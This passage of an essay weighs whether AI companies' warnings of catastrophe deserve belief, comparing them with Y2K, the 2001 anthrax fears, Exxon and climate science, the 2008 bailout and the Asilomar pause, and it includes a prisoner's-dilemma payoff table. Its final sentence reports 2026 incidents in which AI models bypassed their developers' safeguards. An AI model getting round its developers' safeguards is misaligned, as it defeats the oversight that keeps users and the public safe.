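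The same reader says Newport counted one source twice, by presenting a claim from the head of Hugging Face as a separate finding when the claim only quoted Fort's experiment. McAfee's figure of five million seemed to gain independent support in much the same way. People who doubt an alarm can make this mistake as easily as those who spread it.

Hubinger's 10% is more like the five million, because no laboratory can test it and reporters repeat it. When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the figure, he called it "not unreasonable", and Prospect complains that the presenter could only reply "Wow". Hinton's agreement counts for something because he has thought about the question independently, but he had not measured anything either. A company's claims about what a model can do today therefore deserve a different kind of scrutiny from its employees' forecasts of extinction, and evidence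 for the claims doesn't automatically support the forecasts.

### Y2K, in opposite senses

Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, grants that the Y2K bug was real, but says that fear of it caused a spending frenzy and that corporations now profit from anxiety about AI. Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up Into*, suspects that somebody staged the incidents behind the latest alarm, though he admits there is "no direct proof". Anyone who believes, as President Clinton's adviser John Koskinen did, that the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster can use the same case to argue for a similar effort on AI.

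The history of Y2K doesn't fully support either use, because some repairs were well worth the money but the most frightening projections were far too high. An alarm about AI could be partly right in the same way. But programmers fully understood the date fault and knew how to fix it, whereas there is no agreed fix for AI that escapes control. Y2K also had a deadline, after which everyone could see what had failed.

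Willies's comparison has another weakness. Y2K spending mostly paid for repairs or replacements, whereas most current AI spending pays for building more of the technology that people are warning about. If fear were driving AI spending as it drove Y2K spending in 1999, most of the money should be going to safety research.

Most small firms were well served in 2000 by "fix on failure", the policy of repairing date-related computer faults only after they caused problems. The same policy would suit many faults in AI products, such as a chatbot's bad cooking advice, which can be corrected later. It fails if the first serious failure cannot be undone. AI companies say they fear such a failure, but their critics doubt that it would happen.

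### Biodefence and the limits of disclosure

Sacks counts Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons among the company's exaggerations. The warnings raise the question of how much an untrained person could do with the right help, which also divided experts after 2001. An AI company knows what its model will explain to a user, but it has no special knowledge of whether that user could grow the organism. Outside biologists are better placed to judge this, as they were when Richard Danzig called resistant anthrax easy to make.

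The companies' interest in selling AI is far better known than Danzig's directorship was. Even so, the experiments with advisers suggest that a senator who hears a warning from Anthropic's Amodei would do better to ask someone who has tested the model for a second estimate than to guess how much to discount his warning for that interest.

### Climate science and Exxon

Critics were wrong to conclude from climate scientists' grants that their temperature forecasts were false, and the same inference would be unsafe for AI. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value is a reason to check its claims, and LeCun's $3 billion company is a reason to check his reassurance, but neither figure shows who is right.

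The comparison with climate science is of limited use in judging warnings about AI. Temperature measurements confirmed climate scientists' forecasts, but nobody has half a century of measurements to compare with forecasts of AI catastrophe. Accurate warnings in one field also don't show that warnings in another are accurate. An AI researcher who cites the climate record to show that worried experts are usually right has chosen a favourable case and left out exaggerated warnings such as those about the Michelangelo computer virus.

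AI developers resemble Exxon more than the climatologists in that they profit from the product that may do the harm. But Exxon's chief executive publicly cast doubt on the danger, whereas AI companies have announced it themselves. Their warnings are admissions against interest and deserve extra weight, as Exxon's internal forecasts do, if they lose the companies business, but deserve less if they attract investors. The critics and Alexander disagree about which effect the warnings have, so they interpret the same essay by Amodei in opposite ways.

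### 2008: when only insiders have the data

Paulson and Bernanke could learn things about the banks that most members of Congress could not. AI developers have a similar advantage with models they haven't released. Newport says it was hard to tell how much better Mythos was because Anthropic had kept it private. He concludes that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them.

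Members of Congress who followed Newport's rule in 2008 and waited for proof would have ignored a true warning. The rule is reasonable for a product announcement, where waiting a few weeks for a test matters little, but it is riskier when the harm might happen before the test is done. Governments can avoid choosing between waiting and taking the companies' word by arranging access for inspectors in advance.

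The bailout is also a reason to judge a danger and its remedy separately, since Paulson was right about the run but soon dropped his own plan. Someone could similarly accept everything Amodei says about the danger but reject an approval agency. Sacks takes nearly the opposite view, that the fears are excessive but companies that hold them should act on them. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability, which lets people sue over harm they suffer, to approval in advance. Liability works for a faulty car but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

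Unlike the banks, AI developers have not asked for a rescue, though they may become large enough to need one. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding* (2026) describes an October letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that ordinary people could suffer if Anthropic's public offering went wrong. Infobae explains that index funds, which hold many Americans' retirement savings, would have to buy the shares whatever the price. That gives Anthropic a new reason to sound calm. In 2008, officials gave in to a similar temptation when they called nine banks "healthy", and a company with millions of indirect shareholders might one day do the same.

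### Asilomar, the closest case

Like AI developers, the biologists of 1974 warned about something they were making themselves, and this has made Asilomar the most popular comparison. *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific* (Fountain, 2026) presents Asilomar as a collective action problem that scientists solved. Oh describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of such a problem. The invented numbers below illustrate this dilemma. Each company prefers a higher number.

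| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | Company 3, rival 3 | Company 0, rival 4 |
| **Company continues** | Company 4, rival 0 | Company 1, rival 1 |

The company does better by continuing whatever the rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival continues. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused.

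This answers part of a challenge that Sacks put to Amodei in September. In Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’*, Sacks says it makes no sense to run a leading AI company while believing that such AI will end humanity, and adds, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." A company in the position shown in the table could sincerely want everyone to pause and still refuse to stop alone. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would also offer to pause if everyone else did, knowing that its rivals were unlikely to accept. The numbers also depend on winning being worth a great deal. If a company thought its own work added much to the risk of extinction, it should value continuing far less, which would make Sacks's challenge much harder to answer.

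Paul Berg stopped alone in 1971, when his laboratory was ahead and nobody else had promised to stop. The nearest equivalent in AI was Anthropic's commitment to pause its own development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Mint reports that the company removed this commitment in February 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Fortune it wants to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed. That is a coherent reason to keep going, but it requires no sacrifice from the company and can justify almost any speed.

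Anthropic has made other sacrifices. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) reports that the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for war, after which the American government treated it as a risk to national security. This is evidence that its leaders are generally sincere. It is less relevant to whether they exaggerate the danger of extinction, since a company could object to military uses without believing that AI might kill everyone.

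The largest difference between the biologists' situation and that of AI developers is money. The race for insulin led one laboratory to keep working after it discovered that it had broken the rules, and AI companies are competing for far more. The biologists' rules also never bound companies that spent their own money, as nearly all the leading AI developers do.

Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) draws a different lesson from the same period, recommending the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as the better model. It also credits the board's rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to the city, though Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted it anyway. The board's members had no stake in the research, but they decided only about laboratories in one city. A similar board could examine how a company tests its models, but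 it could not stop a rival abroad.

### Two features with no close match

TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* reviews old panics about computers, nanotechnology and modified food, and predicts that someone will write about the great AI panic in thirty years. It concedes that alarms from a technology's own makers are new. This overlooks the biologists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, although they were not selling it at the time. McAfee sold protection against a virus that other people had written. AI developers, by contrast, warn that the product they sell might become impossible to control, and ask for limits on every company's AI while continuing to sell their own.

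People usually discount a seller's warning because they assume that fear will lead customers to buy the seller's remedy. Fear may have had that effect with Mythos, because the model that could attack software could also repair it, and Anthropic was introducing it to some of the world's largest companies. But no such remedy is on sale for extinction, so this reason for discounting an antivirus company's warnings doesn't apply to warnings about extinction.

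The AI case is also new in that some of the hazards caused real incidents in 2026, while the argument continued. These included security breaches in which AI models bypassed their developers' safeguards.
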